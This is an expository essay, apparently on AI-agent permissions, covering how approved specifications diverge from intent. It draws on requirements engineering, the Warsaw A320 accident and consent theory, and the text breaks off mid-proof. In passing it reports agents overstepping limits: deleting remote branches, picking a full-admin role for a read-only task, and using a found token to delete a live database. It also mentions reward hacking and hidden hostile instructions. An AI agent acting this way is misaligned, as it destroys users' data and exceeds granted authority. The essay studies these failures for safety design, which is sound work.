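# The gap between an approved task specification and what the approving human meant

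## From a request to an approved task: terms and a worked example

An AI agent is a system that connects a language model to software tools, so it can delete files, send email, run code or spend money as well as write text. Because these actions can do damage, many agents ask a person for permission at some point. The person sees a plan, a task description or a list of access rights, and clicks to approve it. This approval is meant to keep the agent's actions in line with what the person wants. Doctors and software engineers faced the same problem with consent forms and requirements documents long before agents existed.

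The path from request to action usually has five steps. A person asks for something in everyday language. A model, or sometimes an engineer, turns the request into a description precise enough to act on. The person approves the description. The system works out which access rights the job needs, and then the agent acts. Real products merge or reorder these steps. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) reviews 21 proposed systems and sorts them by how users state a policy, how the system derives internal rules from it, and how it enforces those rules while the agent runs. In five of the 21, the user writes no policy, and a model predicts one from the request or its context.

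### The terms

Intent is what the approver wants done and wants left alone, including conditions they never put into words. The specification is the explicit task description that the system acts on, whether it is a formula, a set of rules, a set of tests or a structured plan. Approval is a person's authorisation for a system to proceed on a specification, plan or action. The approver's reading is how they understand the specification, which may differ from what is written.

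A derived permission is a right to act that the approver did not state but that a system or model inferred from the approved task. Effective permission is what an agent can actually do once the computer has resolved all rules, groups, defaults and conflicts. The idea comes from system administration, where one setting is not enough to determine what a user can do. Microsoft's *Understand effective permissions* gives the example of a user who has Read permission on a file but also belongs to a group with Modify permission, and so ends up with Modify. A Deny rule overrides an Allow rule at the same level, but an Allow on a subfolder can override a Deny on the folder above it.

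Writers on AI safety have often used fewer distinctions. *Key Concepts in AI Safety Specification in Machine Learning*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, distinguishes the task the designer wants, the proxy objective the designer specifies for training, and what the system does. These three levels suit a developer who writes an objective and watches the result, but they don't cover access rights or a person who approves a specification that a model wrote.

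Security researchers sometimes use "intent" for something narrower than a wish. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents*, separate expressed intent (the request as the user stated it), inferred intent (a classifier's interpretation of the request) and authorized intent (the part of that interpretation that standing policy allows). They define intent this way because software can check a record of a request but not a state of mind. But their inferred intent is already a specification in the sense used here, and it can be wrong about what the person wanted.

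### An invented example

The following case is invented. An office manager looks after a shared drive of 9,600 files and tells an agent to "delete the old test files". She means 380 files left over from a software project. The model turns her request into a rule: delete every file whose name begins with "test" and that has not changed for 90 days. The rule matches 412 files. Of those, 372 are files she meant, and the other 40 are customer testimonials and test certificates. The rule does not match the remaining eight files she meant, either because their names begin with "old_test" or because a script changed them last month. She approves the rule. The storage service can grant delete permission only for the whole drive, so the agent receives that permission.

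| Files | Number |
|---|---|
| The agent's permission lets it delete | 9,600 |
| The approved rule matches | 412 |
| The manager means | 380 |
| The rule matches and she means | 372 |
| The rule matches but she does not mean | 40 |
| She means but the rule misses | 8 |

The rule is decent as a search, since it finds 98 percent of what she wanted, but much worse as an instruction to delete. Roughly one deletion in ten is a mistake, and losing a certificate probably does more harm than keeping a stale test file.

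### Four failures

The specification departs from intent in the 40 wrong matches and the eight misses. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which describes the permission system in the company's coding agent, gives a similar real example, adapted from an internal incident log. A user asked the agent to "clean up old branches" (branches are parallel lines of work on the same code). The agent listed the branches on the remote server, built a name pattern and issued a delete command, although the user may have meant only the branches on their own machine.

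Even a very short request can be ambiguous in this way. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) gives the example of a request to "remove duplicates" from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4. This could mean keeping one copy of each number, which gives 1, 2, 3, 4, or removing every number that repeats, which gives 1, 3, 4. A computer can check a program against either version, which is called verification. Choosing the version people want is called validation, and Lahiri argues that the user is the only authority on that. An agent that deletes exactly the 412 files passes verification, whether or not that is what the user meant.

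A different failure happens when the approver misreads the specification. Suppose the screen shows the manager the full rule, and she thinks it covers only files whose names begin with the word "test". The rule actually matches any name that begins with those four letters, including "testimonial". She can also misread a correct rule, and then either refuse it needlessly or approve it and be surprised later. The system's log looks the same whether or not she understood the rule.

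The agent's permission also exceeds the specification. It needs to delete 412 files and can delete 9,188 others. It may never touch those others, but if something else goes wrong, such as a mistaken step or a hostile instruction hidden in a document, nothing stops it from overreach, meaning any action beyond the assigned task, whether or not a rule allowed it. Zhu and Wang point out that a broad credential can be legitimate. An organisation may let an agent both read and export records because different jobs need both, but a request for a summary gives no reason to export anything.

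Whether a narrower right exists depends on the service. Google Drive offers developers one right over all of a user's files and another, which Google recommends, over only the files the user uses with the developer's app. Even the narrower right may include files that the task doesn't need. And when a narrower right is available, people or agents may not choose it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an internal request to set up read-only billing access, where the agent chose a role with full administrative control of the account. An automated check caught the mismatch.

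An agent can also have excess permission that no system derived from its task. Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, recounts how an agent deleted the live database of a customer of Railway, a hosting company. To fix an unrelated problem, the agent used an access token it had found on the user's machine to make a deletion that nobody had asked for. The token gave access to everything in the account, although Railway also issues tokens for a single project. The token was part of the agent's effective permission only because it was stored on that machine.

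The Railway case also shows that an action can have effects people don't expect. On the company's dashboard, users had 48 hours to undo this type of deletion. Through the programming interface, the same deletion took effect at once and cascaded, which made the backups look unavailable. Railway recovered the data and has since added the 48-hour delay to the interface. The office manager could have a similar problem if she assumes that the drive has a recycle bin and it has none, even if the rule and the reading of it are flawless and the right to delete covers exactly 380 files. Requirements engineers call the existence of the recycle bin a domain assumption, a fact that must be true for meeting the specification to achieve the purpose.

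### What approval can catch

*I* is the set of files the manager means, *S* is the set the rule matches, and *R* is the set she believes it matches. Her files are safe from the rule if *S* equals *I*. But she cannot see *S* directly, so when the screen prompts her to decide, she compares *R* with *I*.

If *R* equals *S*, she sees testimonials and certificates in the set and sends the rule back. If *R* equals *I* but *S* does not, she approves in good faith and loses 40 files. If *S* equals *I* but *R* does not, she may turn down a rule that would have done exactly what she wanted. So approval catches a specification that departs from intent only to the extent that the approver reads it accurately, however careful and honest she is.

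An accurate reading also takes more than understanding the words. The manager may know exactly what "begins with test" means and still not remember that the sales team keeps testimonials on the drive. A list of the 412 matching names would help her notice this if she went through it, but it would leave out the eight files the rule misses. She could also know *S* exactly without learning that the agent can delete all 9,600 files or that the drive has no recycle bin. Her approval of the rule doesn't cover those facts unless the screen also shows the permission and the consequences.

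### Wishes unspoken and wishes unformed

The figure of 380 rests on the convenient but unrealistic assumption that the manager had decided whether each file on the drive should go. Suppose the drive also holds recordings from tests of a product the company has since dropped. She may not have thought about them at all.

Ram, Kumaran and colleagues (2026), in *How Systems Treat Intent*, examined 198 interactive AI systems and asked what each design assumes about details the user left open. A detail is underexpressed when the user has an answer but hasn't conveyed it. For example, the certificates must stay, but the manager didn't think to mention them. A detail is indeterminate when the user has no answer yet but would accept some options and reject others on seeing them, as with the recordings. A detail is underconstrained when any reasonable choice will do, such as the order in which the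 agent deletes the files.

These call for different remedies. A question, or a proposed interpretation that the user can correct, may be enough to bring out an unexpressed condition, but a question can't bring out a wish the user hasn't formed yet. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DiscoverLLM*, give the example of a user who wants a personal essay in "maybe a unique tone". The assistant asks which tone, and the user doesn't know. One draft is too emotional and the next too distant. The user needs several more turns to recognise that they want an essay that reveals something personal with restraint.

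Kim and colleagues tested the idea mainly on simulated users with a built-in hierarchy of wishes, from vague to specific. Telling one small model to help users discover their intent lowered its discovery score on a drawing task from 45.6 to 40.0 percent, because it mostly asked clarifying questions that the simulated users could not answer. Another small model given the same instruction offered concrete options, and its score on creative writing rose from 35.2 to 39.0 percent. These results partly follow from the simulator's design, because simulated users cannot state a wish they have not yet discovered. A study with 75 participants is better evidence that the approach helps real people. The model that Kim and colleagues trained left participants more satisfied and shortened the writing tasks.

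Reading an unwanted draft wastes a minute, but the office manager cannot safely delete the recordings to find out whether she wants them, unless she can preview the deletion or reliably undo it.

Ram and colleagues found that almost none of the 198 systems in their sample distinguish a tentative preference from a firm commitment. An ordinary "allow" button doesn't either. They also argue that when a system generates options and the user picks one, different options would have produced a different intent. If that is right, an approval screen can shape the intent it is supposed to check. Their sample covers writing, coding and design but not operational control, so applying their findings to file deletion is an analogy. They also coded what the designs presuppose and had no access to what the users had in mind.

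### What the evidence can test

The gap is hard to measure because nobody can directly observe what the approving human meant. In *Protecting the System, Stranding the User*, Bhatia and Neuman (2026) distinguish whether a proposed action would follow the rules from whether it would do what the user wanted. A system can check the rules in advance and confirm the answer afterwards. They argue that it can never confirm what the user wanted, because later feedback is a noisy proxy that depends heavily on how things turned out. They conclude that a system can only estimate intent and should never call it verified. This may be too strong for the easy cases. If the manager sees that a certificate was deleted, she will know at once that she never wanted it gone. But the argument looks right for the recordings, because she had no settled wish about them at the time.

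Experimenters avoid the difficulty by assigning participants an intent. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) borrows a distinction from AgentDojo, a security benchmark for agents, between an assigned task and actions outside it, so the researchers know which actions count as overreach. The drawback is that participants may guard someone else's wishes less carefully than they would guard their own files. Experiments on formal specifications have a similar advantage, because a formula has a definite meaning against which researchers can score a person's reading. Studies of medical consent test how well patients understood what they agreed to, though no machine then acts on the form.

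Usage records cover real users with something to lose. They can show how often people approve, but not what those people thought they were approving. Interviews come closer to showing that, but they rely on people's own accounts. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, participants cared whether the rules allowed an action, but also whether it matched what they wanted and whether they could undo it. In specification gaming, a system's behaviour satisfies the specification but defeats its purpose. Such cases show that this can happen with or without an approver. Trials of new approval screens can test whether a different display improves the approver's reading.

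Measurement cannot answer some of the questions. Philosophers of consent ask whether the manager permitted the loss of the certificates by approving the rule. Requirements engineers ask which facts about the drive had to be true for the rule to serve her purpose, and why the text she approved mentioned none of them.

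## What requirements engineering says a specification leaves out

Requirements engineering is the branch of software engineering that works out what a system is for and writes it down in a form programmers can use. Michael Jackson and Pamela Zave developed an influential account of it in the 1990s, which explains why the office manager's rule left out how her colleagues name their files. Specifications omit such facts on purpose. Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, defines a specification as a restricted kind of requirement, with enough information to build the machine "without further environment knowledge". Whoever wrote the rule "delete files whose names begin with test" needed to find out what the sales team keeps on the drive, so that the programmer implementing it wouldn't have to.

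### A turnstile at the zoo

*Deriving Specifications from Requirements* (Jackson and Zave, 1995) works through the software for a zoo turnstile. The zoo wants nobody to enter without paying, and it wants anyone who has paid to be able to enter. These requirements are about visitors and money. The computer cannot detect an entry. It receives one signal when someone inserts a coin and another when someone pushes the barrier halfway, and it can send signals to lock or unlock the barrier.

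A specification may mention only what happens at the boundary between the machine and the world. It may constrain only events that the machine controls, and it must not depend on future events. "Entries must never exceed payments" is therefore not a specification, because the machine can't detect entries and can't make anyone insert a coin.

To get from the requirement to a specification, the engineer needs facts about the turnstile that hold whatever the software does. Nobody can enter without first pushing the barrier, the next visitor can't push until the last one has gone through, and nobody can push a locked barrier. So if the software keeps the barrier locked unless there is an unused payment, then at every moment

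entries ≤ pushes ≤ coins.

The first inequality comes from the mechanics of the turnstile. The second comes from the software, with the help of a lock that works. The usual way to write the general pattern is

W, S ⊢ R

where W stands for the domain assumptions, S for the specification and R for the requirement (no longer the manager's reading of her rule). The symbol in the middle means that R follows logically from W and S together. Zave credits the framework with making it possible to say exactly when requirements engineering has succeeded. Roughly, it has succeeded when people want R, W is true, a programmer can build S, and R follows from the other two.

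If a child climbs over the barrier, W is false. The software still satisfies S, but the zoo loses the price of a ticket.

No machine could meet the second requirement as literally stated, since a police cordon or the rest of the queue can stop a visitor who has paid from entering. Jackson and Zave weaken it to require only that the machine not prevent entry. That is sensible, but someone who asked for the original requirement might approve the final text without noticing the change.

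For the office manager, R is that the 380 leftover files are deleted and everything else is kept. Her rule achieves this only if every leftover file has a name beginning with "test", no other old file does, and nothing has changed the leftovers for 90 days. These conditions are nearly true, but the rule also deletes 40 files she needed to keep and misses eight of the leftovers.

Some parts of W are safer to assume than others. Van Lamsweerde's *From Worlds to Machines* separates laws of nature from hypotheses (nobody uses a handbrake below minus 50 degrees) and from expectations about people (drivers press the accelerator when they want to set off). Its example is a controller that releases a car's handbrake when the engine speeds up. An engineer who thought only about handbrakes would miss that the engine also speeds up when the air conditioner starts. A rule based only on engine speed would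 therefore release the brake of a parked car when someone inside turned on the air conditioner.

### The Warsaw landing

On 14 September 1993 a Lufthansa Airbus A320 ran off the end of a runway in Warsaw, hit an embankment and caught fire. Two of the 70 people on board died. An airliner slows down with wheel brakes, reverse thrust from the engines, and ground spoilers, which are panels on the wings that reduce lift and press the wheels onto the runway. O'Reilly's *Reliability requirements*, a textbook section on the accident, explains that reverse thrust in flight would be catastrophic. A safety feature therefore blocked it until sensors indicated a landing.

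*Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw, 1994) gives the exact conditions. Reverse thrust required the shock absorbers on both main landing gear legs to be compressed, which took a load of at least 6,300 kg on each leg. Spoilers required either the same compression or wheels turning at more than 72 knots on both legs. The wheel brakes had a separate condition, also based on wheel speed.

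In Jackson and Zave's terms, a plausible reconstruction for reverse thrust looks like this:

- R: the pilots can use reverse thrust when the aircraft is on the ground, and never in the air.
- S: reverse thrust responds to the pilots' levers only when both shock absorbers are compressed.
- W: both shock absorbers are compressed whenever the aircraft is on the ground, and at no other time.

Other pilots had reported wind shear, a sudden change of wind, so the crew approached about 20 knots faster than usual. The tower's wind data was out of date, and the aircraft had a strong tailwind. The pilot banked to the right against a crosswind, and the right leg touched first, 770 metres along a 2,800-metre runway. The crew thought both legs were down. They tried the brakes and, four seconds after touchdown, set the levers to full reverse, but neither had any effect. The left leg registered contact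 nine seconds after the right, with 1,275 metres of runway remaining. The spoilers and reversers then worked, and the wheel brakes began working about four seconds later. The aircraft left the runway at 72 knots. The commission estimated that it needed about 310 more metres to stop.

W had failed in one direction only. Compressed shock absorbers did mean that an aircraft was on the ground, but this aircraft was on the ground without compressing both of them. The alternative condition for the spoilers failed as well. Leyman (1996), in *Engineering Analysis of the Landing Sequence*, concluded that the tyres were sliding on a film of water and never reached the required speed. (He describes that condition as needing one fast wheel, where the commission says both legs. It failed on either version.)

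There is also some doubt about what "on the ground" should mean. Leyman estimated that at 149 knots, with the right and nose wheels on the runway, the wings still carried 49.5 of the aircraft's roughly 59 tonnes. Jackson and Zave want engineers to write a "designation" for each basic term, a careful description of how to recognise what it refers to in the world. To write one for "on the ground", engineers would have had to decide whether an aircraft in that condition had landed.

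The accident has since become a teaching example. According to O'Reilly's *Safety requirements*, from the same textbook, the inquiry showed that the braking software had met its specification, and "the software worked, but the system failed". This is a fair reading of the facts, but the commission itself named the crew's decisions as the cause, and added that the aircraft's design features and the limited information in its manual had affected the crew's actions. It also found that the crew had no way to override the lock-out, and recommended that Airbus look into an emergency override.

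Leyman's calculations support both sides. The aircraft would have stopped within 2,510 metres if the logic had needed only one main leg and the nose wheel, as on later Airbus models. It would have stopped in 2,225 metres if the crew had kept to the speed and tailwind limits in Lufthansa's manual. Ladkin (1996) reports that engineers who discussed the accident disagreed over whether it was a failure of requirements, a design fault or a misuse of the aircraft.

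According to Leyman, the braking logic worked at up to 23 knots above the normal approach speed. Airbus's manual let pilots add 15 knots in wind shear, which left a margin of eight knots. Lufthansa's let them add 20, which left three. The aircraft came in 29 knots fast. So W included an expectation about how pilots fly, and nobody approving the braking rule could have learned from reading it that the airline's manual had used up most of the margin.

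### What a proof can settle

In *What are requirements?*, Easterbrook (2004) gives two criteria for verification: the program must satisfy the specification (S), and the specification must satisfy the requirements (R), provided that the assumptions about the domain (W) hold. This is a little wider than the usual sense of verification, which is checking a program against its specification. The two criteria for validation are that people have found all the relevant requirements and all the relevant facts about the domain.

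A proof can in principle settle both verification questions, because each compares one written statement with another. No proof can settle validation, which compares written statements with people and the world. Easterbrook's example is a door that opens to a valid password. Flawless software may keep strangers out of an office, but it fails in a care home where residents forget their passwords and share them.

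Lahiri argues that only the user can validate a specification. But users can't examine every case, so he proposes two measures based on a set of tests, each consisting of an input and its correct output. A specification is sound for those tests if it accepts every correct output. To measure completeness, a program changes the correct outputs into wrong ones and calculates what fraction the specification rejects.

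Lahiri applies them to a specification that GPT-4 wrote for a function returning the common elements of two lists. Expert reviewers had labelled it "strong". It says that if an element is in the result, then it is in both lists, and that the result has no repeats. The first condition runs in one direction only, like the assumption that held at Warsaw. It never says that an element in both lists must be in the result. The correction replaces "if" with "if and only if". For the lists 1, 2, 3 and 2, 3, 4, the two versions compare as follows:

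| Proposed result | Original specification | Corrected specification |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 3 | accepts | accepts |
| empty list | accepts | rejects |
| 2 | accepts | rejects |
| 2, 2, 3 | rejects | rejects |
| 2, 5 | rejects | rejects |
| 3, 2 | accepts | accepts |

The second to fifth rows are clearly wrong answers. The original specification rejects two of the four, a completeness of 50 percent on this small sample, and the corrected version rejects all four. A program that always returned an empty list would pass the original. Across the full evaluation, the automated measures revealed three mislabelled specifications and two inconsistent ones that human labelling had missed.

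The last row is harder because whether 3, 2 is a wrong answer depends on whether the user cares about order, which no calculation can settle. The measures find holes relative to the tests, so someone still has to decide what the tests should expect. A function on lists is also an easy subject for these measures because it needs almost no W, whereas deleting files or landing aircraft needs a lot.

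*Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) separates three gaps, which its examples about data storage can illustrate. A requirement gap is a difference between what people want and what they wrote. For example, the specification "put and get values" may omit that a value must survive a crash. A model gap is a difference between the assumed world and the real one. A proof that data survives a crash may assume that the disk saves data when told to, and the actual disk may not. There is an evaluation gap if a test suite accepts a program that breaks a written requirement in a case the tests don't cover. The paper also uses the first two gaps to explain reward hacking, where an AI system scores well by exploiting what the requirements or model omit.

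Their letters overlap confusingly with the older ones:

| | Jackson and Zave's account | Krentsel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What people want, written or not | no letter | I |
| Written statement of what should hold in the world | R | R |
| Written behaviour of the machine at its boundary | S | R |
| Assumptions about the world | W | M |
| The world as it is | no letter | W |
| The procedure that accepts or rejects a program | no letter | E |

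Merging R and S makes the category of a failure depend on what people wrote down. If the Warsaw requirement was "reverse thrust works on the ground", the accident exposed a model gap, because the assumption about shock absorbers was false. If people wrote down only "reverse thrust works when both shock absorbers are compressed", the accident exposed a requirement gap. This may partly explain why the engineers in Ladkin's account couldn't agree.

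A sound proof closes the evaluation gap, and Krentsel and colleagues cite real systems where this has happened. The other two gaps remain except in small, closed problems. Their example of such a problem is a circuit that adds two 8-bit numbers, where anyone can state the full requirement and list every input. Even there, the proof covers the arithmetic but does not cover heat or power consumption.

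*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, proposes using proofs of this kind to make powerful AI safe. In this approach, a world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects the world, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. The world model is Jackson and Zave's W. The safety specification is closer to their R than to their S, because it concerns effects in the world.

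Dalrymple and colleagues accept that the guarantee is only as good as these two inputs. They propose making both explicit enough for people to audit, and they rank world models that human experts have fully audited above black-box simulators learned from data. This would be a real gain, because an expert can dispute a written assumption and can't do much with billions of network weights. But Krentsel and colleagues warn that a proof from a false model "certifies the wrong thing, persuasively". A proof inside the model can't check whether the model has left out something important, so the audit still depends on human judgement about that.

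### Does approving the rule approve the assumptions?

Arguably, the office manager accepted W when she approved S. The rule was useful to her only if people named their files in the way it depended on. She wanted the old test files gone, so she was relying on people doing this, and the risk that they didn't was hers. This argument has some force, particularly because she could have found out about the testimonials more easily than the model that wrote the rule could.

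Relying on a fact is different from approving it. Jackson and Zave distinguish descriptions in the optative mood, which express wishes, from those in the indicative, which state what is true regardless of the machine. The requirements (R) and the specification (S) are wishes, which a person with authority can grant or refuse. The domain knowledge (W) is a set of factual claims. Van Lamsweerde notes that engineers can negotiate or weaken prescriptions but not descriptions. An approver can only believe W or accept the risk that it is false. If she doesn't know what W contains, she can do neither deliberately, and her approval is not a check on W.

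Printing W on the approval screen would be of limited help. The list has no natural end. It includes naming habits, the recycle bin, the backups and any script that reads the files, and most of it will be true but uninteresting. The approver may also lack the knowledge to judge it. *Domain Knowledge in Requirements Engineering* (2025), a survey of research, finds that validating requirements depends heavily on such knowledge. Few people who read "both shock absorbers are compressed" would realize that a fast landing on a wet runway might not compress them both. Leyman needed an aerodynamic model to work out the margins.

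It seems better to divide W according to who can find out each part. The manager is the right person to ask whether other people's files might begin with "test". The system could look up whether the drive has a recycle bin, so there is little point in asking her.

### Finding out by trying

Many engineers would reply that nobody gets W right the first time or needs to. Easterbrook argues that every statement of a problem is imperfect and that perfecting one may take more work than it saves. Understanding improves as people go back and forth between the problem and trial solutions, and users who see a prototype usually think of things they hadn't mentioned. Krentsel and colleagues recommend releasing software to a small group first, monitoring the important assumptions while it runs, and revising the requirements or the model when people reject what they see. The manager's agent could similarly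 delete ten files and let her check the result before it deletes the rest.

This reply is right for most software, but it depends on the first mistake doing little harm and on somebody noticing it. If the drive has no recycle bin and one of the ten files is the only copy of a certificate, she learns that W was false only after losing the certificate. If nobody needs the certificate until an inspection next year, she learns this too late to correct the rule.

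People can miss rare events even when they are watching closely. The aircraft that crashed at Warsaw had already made about 6,700 flights. By a standard statistical rule, after *n* trials without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95 percent confidence. For 6,700 landings without a failure, that is about one in 2,200, far too high for an airline. The rule also applies only if future landings resemble past ones, and few past landings can have combined a storm, a strong tailwind, worn tyres and a touchdown on one leg.

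Krentsel and colleagues propose that an agent take only reversible actions when no responsible person is available, and that irreversible ones require explicit approval. An agent that has processed thousands of refunds below one hundred dollars should stop and ask before its first four-figure refund. Stopping there is reasonable, but the person it asks has no record of large refunds to learn from either, and has to judge the assumptions before anything has tested them.

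## Whether permission extends to what follows from it: the philosophy and logic of consent

Between the manager's approval and the first deletion, the agent does several things she never mentioned. It reads the names of all 9,600 files, obtains the right to delete, and picks a command. If a colleague asked what entitled it to do any of this, the obvious answer would run roughly as follows:

1. She approved the task.
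2. The task entails or requires act A.
3. So she permitted A.

Derived permissions rest on this argument, though people usually don't write it out. Line 1 can be false if she misread the rule. Line 2 is imprecise because "entails or requires" covers several relations that support quite different acts. Line 3 follows from the other two only with a further premise, that permission for a task transfers to whatever the task entails or requires. Philosophers of consent have attacked this premise, and logicians have shown that a plausible-looking version of it leads to absurd results.

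### What a task entails or requires

Some acts follow from the task by logic alone, as deleting files follows from deleting 412 files. Permission for such an act is harmless because it adds nothing. But logic alone doesn't show that the rule covers any particular certificate. That also depends on the drive containing a file called "test certificate boiler", which the manager may not know.

Other acts are necessary means. The agent can't find the matching files without reading the names on the drive, so approving the deletion seems to permit the reading too. Kant held that anyone who wills an end, so far as they are rational, also wills the indispensable means within their power. But a person who learns what the means are can also give up the end. Suppose a colleague has one of the leftover files open, and the agent can delete it only by logging in with his password and closing it. The manager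 didn't know about this when she approved the deletion, and she can consistently say that she would rather keep the file than have the agent use his password.

An agent often has several sufficient means. It could move the files to a recycle bin, erase them outright, or copy the other 9,188 files elsewhere and wipe the whole drive. If permission transferred to every sufficient means, she would have permitted the wipe.

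The right to delete anything on the drive is broader than the task requires, but the storage service offers nothing narrower, so obtaining it is a necessary means to the task. Deleting the other 9,188 files is not a means to anything she approved. The argument from necessity therefore supports holding the right until the job is done, but not deleting any file outside the rule.

### Consent under a description

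The philosopher Onora O'Neill, in *Informed Consent and Genetic Information* (2001), rejects the transfer premise on the grounds that consent is a propositional attitude, a state of mind that, like belief, is directed at a particular description of things. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Frege's Problem* gives an example involving belief. Lois Lane believes that Superman can fly. Superman is Clark Kent, but she doesn't know that, so it seems wrong to conclude that she believes Clark Kent can fly. Philosophers use the term "referential opacity" for cases like this, where swapping one true description for another can turn a true report of someone's attitude into a false one.

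According to O'Neill, consenting to a proposal under one description does not automatically mean consenting to what it logically implies, what it causes, or its finer details. Her example is a patient who agrees to a diagnostic genetic test without understanding what a positive result would mean. This patient has not consented to receiving the bad news. Similarly, the office manager approved the deletion of files whose names begin with "test". The boiler certificate is one of those files, but she didn't approve the deletion under the description "delete the boiler certificate". If deleting the testimonials breaks a page on the company's website, she didn't approve that either.

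O'Neill thinks we can't infer that she consented tacitly from the fact that she could have objected and didn't, because the same reasoning would suggest that people consent to everything they fail to protest against. People may also stay silent because they didn't notice, are lazy, or fear what would happen if they objected.

This shows that the three-line argument isn't valid as it stands. O'Neill draws a larger conclusion, that people consent to rather little and so consent can justify rather little. Without some qualification, that conclusion would make it hard for the agent to justify deleting even the 372 files the approver wanted gone, because each has a size, a date and an author that she never thought about.

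Manson argues in *The Scope of Consent* that agreeing to something is different from permitting it. In his example, a patient lets a clinician take blood, and the clinician uses a syringe made in Scotland. The patient didn't know where the syringe was made, so she didn't agree to have her blood taken with a Scottish syringe, yet the clinician has done nothing wrong. We can't agree to something we know nothing about, but any act we permit will have features we know nothing about. The set of acts that a person permits is the normative scope of their consent, and it can be larger than what they had in mind.

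Manson argues that whether someone would still have consented had they known more is not a general test of whether their consent is valid. So the fact that the patient would have said yes anyway isn't enough to explain why the syringe's origin doesn't matter. In his example, someone has casual sex with a man she finds attractive, then regrets it because he pesters her for weeks. She would have refused had she known he would do this, but her consent was valid. If Manson is right, the fact that the manager would have refused had she seen the full list doesn't settle what she permitted.

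His own answer depends on which norms are in force. A norm forbids doctors to puncture people's skin without consent, but no norm forbids them to use things made in Scotland. The patient therefore has to know that the act is of the forbidden kind and intend to make an exception for it, but she needn't know the rest. This fits Manson and O'Neill's account in *Rethinking informed consent in bioethics* (2007), in which consent sets aside particular obligations, prohibitions and rights in controlled and specific ways. They argue that consent can't be fully specific or fully explicit, and that more specific consent isn't always ethically better. So O'Neill's objection to automatic transfer doesn't require her to demand a complete description.

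The waiver account handles some derived permissions well. If the agent already works on the drive and no norm forbids it to read file names, the manager has nothing to waive, so her approval needn't cover the reading. Deleting files does need a waiver, and whether hers covers the certificates depends on how finely one divides the norms. If the office's only norm is that nobody deletes files from the drive without her permission, then being a certificate, like being made in Scotland, makes no difference to whether her waiver applies. If the office also has a norm against destroying safety records, she has waived the first norm but not the second.

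### Intention or communication

Manson then changes the case so that the patient has a phobia of Scottish things and intends to permit only a non-Scottish syringe. If she tells the clinician so, the restriction binds. If she keeps quiet when she could easily have told the clinician, philosophers disagree about whether using a Scottish syringe wrongs her. Those who think consent is a mental state hold that the clinician does wrong her, though perhaps blamelessly. In *Consent Does Not Require Communication*, Alexander, Hurd and Westen defend a view of this type, that an attitude is enough to change what others may do. Those who think consent is a public act, like a promise, hold that the clinician doesn't wrong her.

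*Permissive consent* (Manson, 2016) gives a case that favours the public view. A woman owns a vintage motorcycle she believes is broken. To please her boss, she tells him to come round and ride it, expecting to pretend to be surprised when it won't start. It starts, and he rides it. In her mind she never gave up her objection, but it is hard to believe he wronged her. The manager would be in much the same position if she carelessly approved a deletion because she assumed the drive had a recycle bin.

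The fullest treatment is Dougherty's book *The Scope of Consent* (2021), which argues that evidence about how to interpret the consent fixes its scope. Woodard's *Review of Tom Dougherty, The Scope of Consent* gives a simple example against the view that private intention fixes it. I invite you to my summer house and tell you to bring your dog, which I believe is a golden retriever but is actually a Labrador. You may bring the dog, even if I privately intended to exclude Labradors.

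Ichikawa (2022) sets out Dougherty's rule in full in *Abstract Methods, Duties of Care, and the Scope of Consent*. An act is within the scope of someone's consent if three conditions hold: they have consented and not withdrawn it; the available evidence sufficiently supports the interpretation that they meant the consent to apply to that act; and the evidence would still support it after the other person had made whatever checks they ought to make. How much support is sufficient depends partly on how bad a misunderstanding would be. Woodard takes "available" to include evidence that the other person has overlooked. So if an agent could have looked at the file names but didn't, they still count as evidence of what the consent covered.

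Ichikawa objects that the rule confuses the duty not to act without consent with the duty to make sure you have it. Suppose you ask to use my garden for a party, and I say yes, but a passing train drowns out my answer. Ichikawa thinks I have consented and that you have a separate duty to make sure. If you hold the party without checking, you are careless about my rights but don't violate them. Under Dougherty's rule, I haven't consented until you have better evidence of what I said. A doctor could therefore bring a biopsy within a patient's consent just by learning more about how the patient speaks, while the patient does nothing.

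Both views require the doctor to check before cutting, so a defender of Dougherty might answer that the disagreement is only about words. But the views differ over an agent that doesn't check and happens to guess right. On Dougherty's rule it acted without permission, while on Ichikawa's view it had permission but was reckless.

*Understanding, Communication, and Consent* sets a stricter condition for valid consent, which is that both parties must share an understanding of how the boundaries between them will change. If the manager thinks the rule covers leftovers and the agent takes it to cover testimonials, they do not share that understanding about the testimonials.

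American courts have had to choose between these views when police search with a suspect's consent. In *Florida v. Jimeno* (1991), the Supreme Court adopted an objective test, based on what a typical reasonable person would have understood by the exchange. Courts still disagree about how far consent extends. *Consent Searches and Outbuildings* (Welty, 2010) reports that an Arizona court found that consent to search a house did not include the shed behind it, while a Pennsylvania court found that it did. Purpose can also narrow a permission that sounds broad. In an example from Welty's *Computer Searches and the Scope of Consent*, an officer whom a suspect allows to search his house for a body may not look in a shoebox, because a body couldn't reasonably be in one. Oregon's Supreme Court rejected the reasonable-person approach in a case about a closed container in a backpack, holding that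 the defendant's actual intent determines the scope of consent (Werboff, 2017, *Oregon Supreme Ct*).

The drive-wide right to delete is like the officer's access to the shoebox. The officer is lawfully in the house and physically able to open the box, but neither fact extends the permission to opening it.

### The logic of "may"

Standard deontic logic, the textbook logic of obligation and permission, contains a purely logical version of the transfer premise. It defines an act as permissible if at least one acceptable course of events includes it. If doing *p* logically guarantees doing *q*, then permission for *p* gives permission for *q*, because any acceptable course of events that includes *p* must also include *q*.

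In 1941 the Danish legal philosopher Alf Ross noticed an odd consequence of this kind of rule for commands, and the same thing happens with permissions. Whoever posts a letter makes it true that they post it or burn it, so permission to post the letter yields permission to post it or burn it. On the technical definition this is trivial, because posting alone makes it true. But in ordinary speech, someone who hears "you may post it or burn it" can choose either. Logicians call this free-choice permission. Adding it as a rule gives the following proof:

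1. You may post the letter. (Given.)
2. You may post the letter or burn it. (From 1, because posting guarantees posting or burning.)
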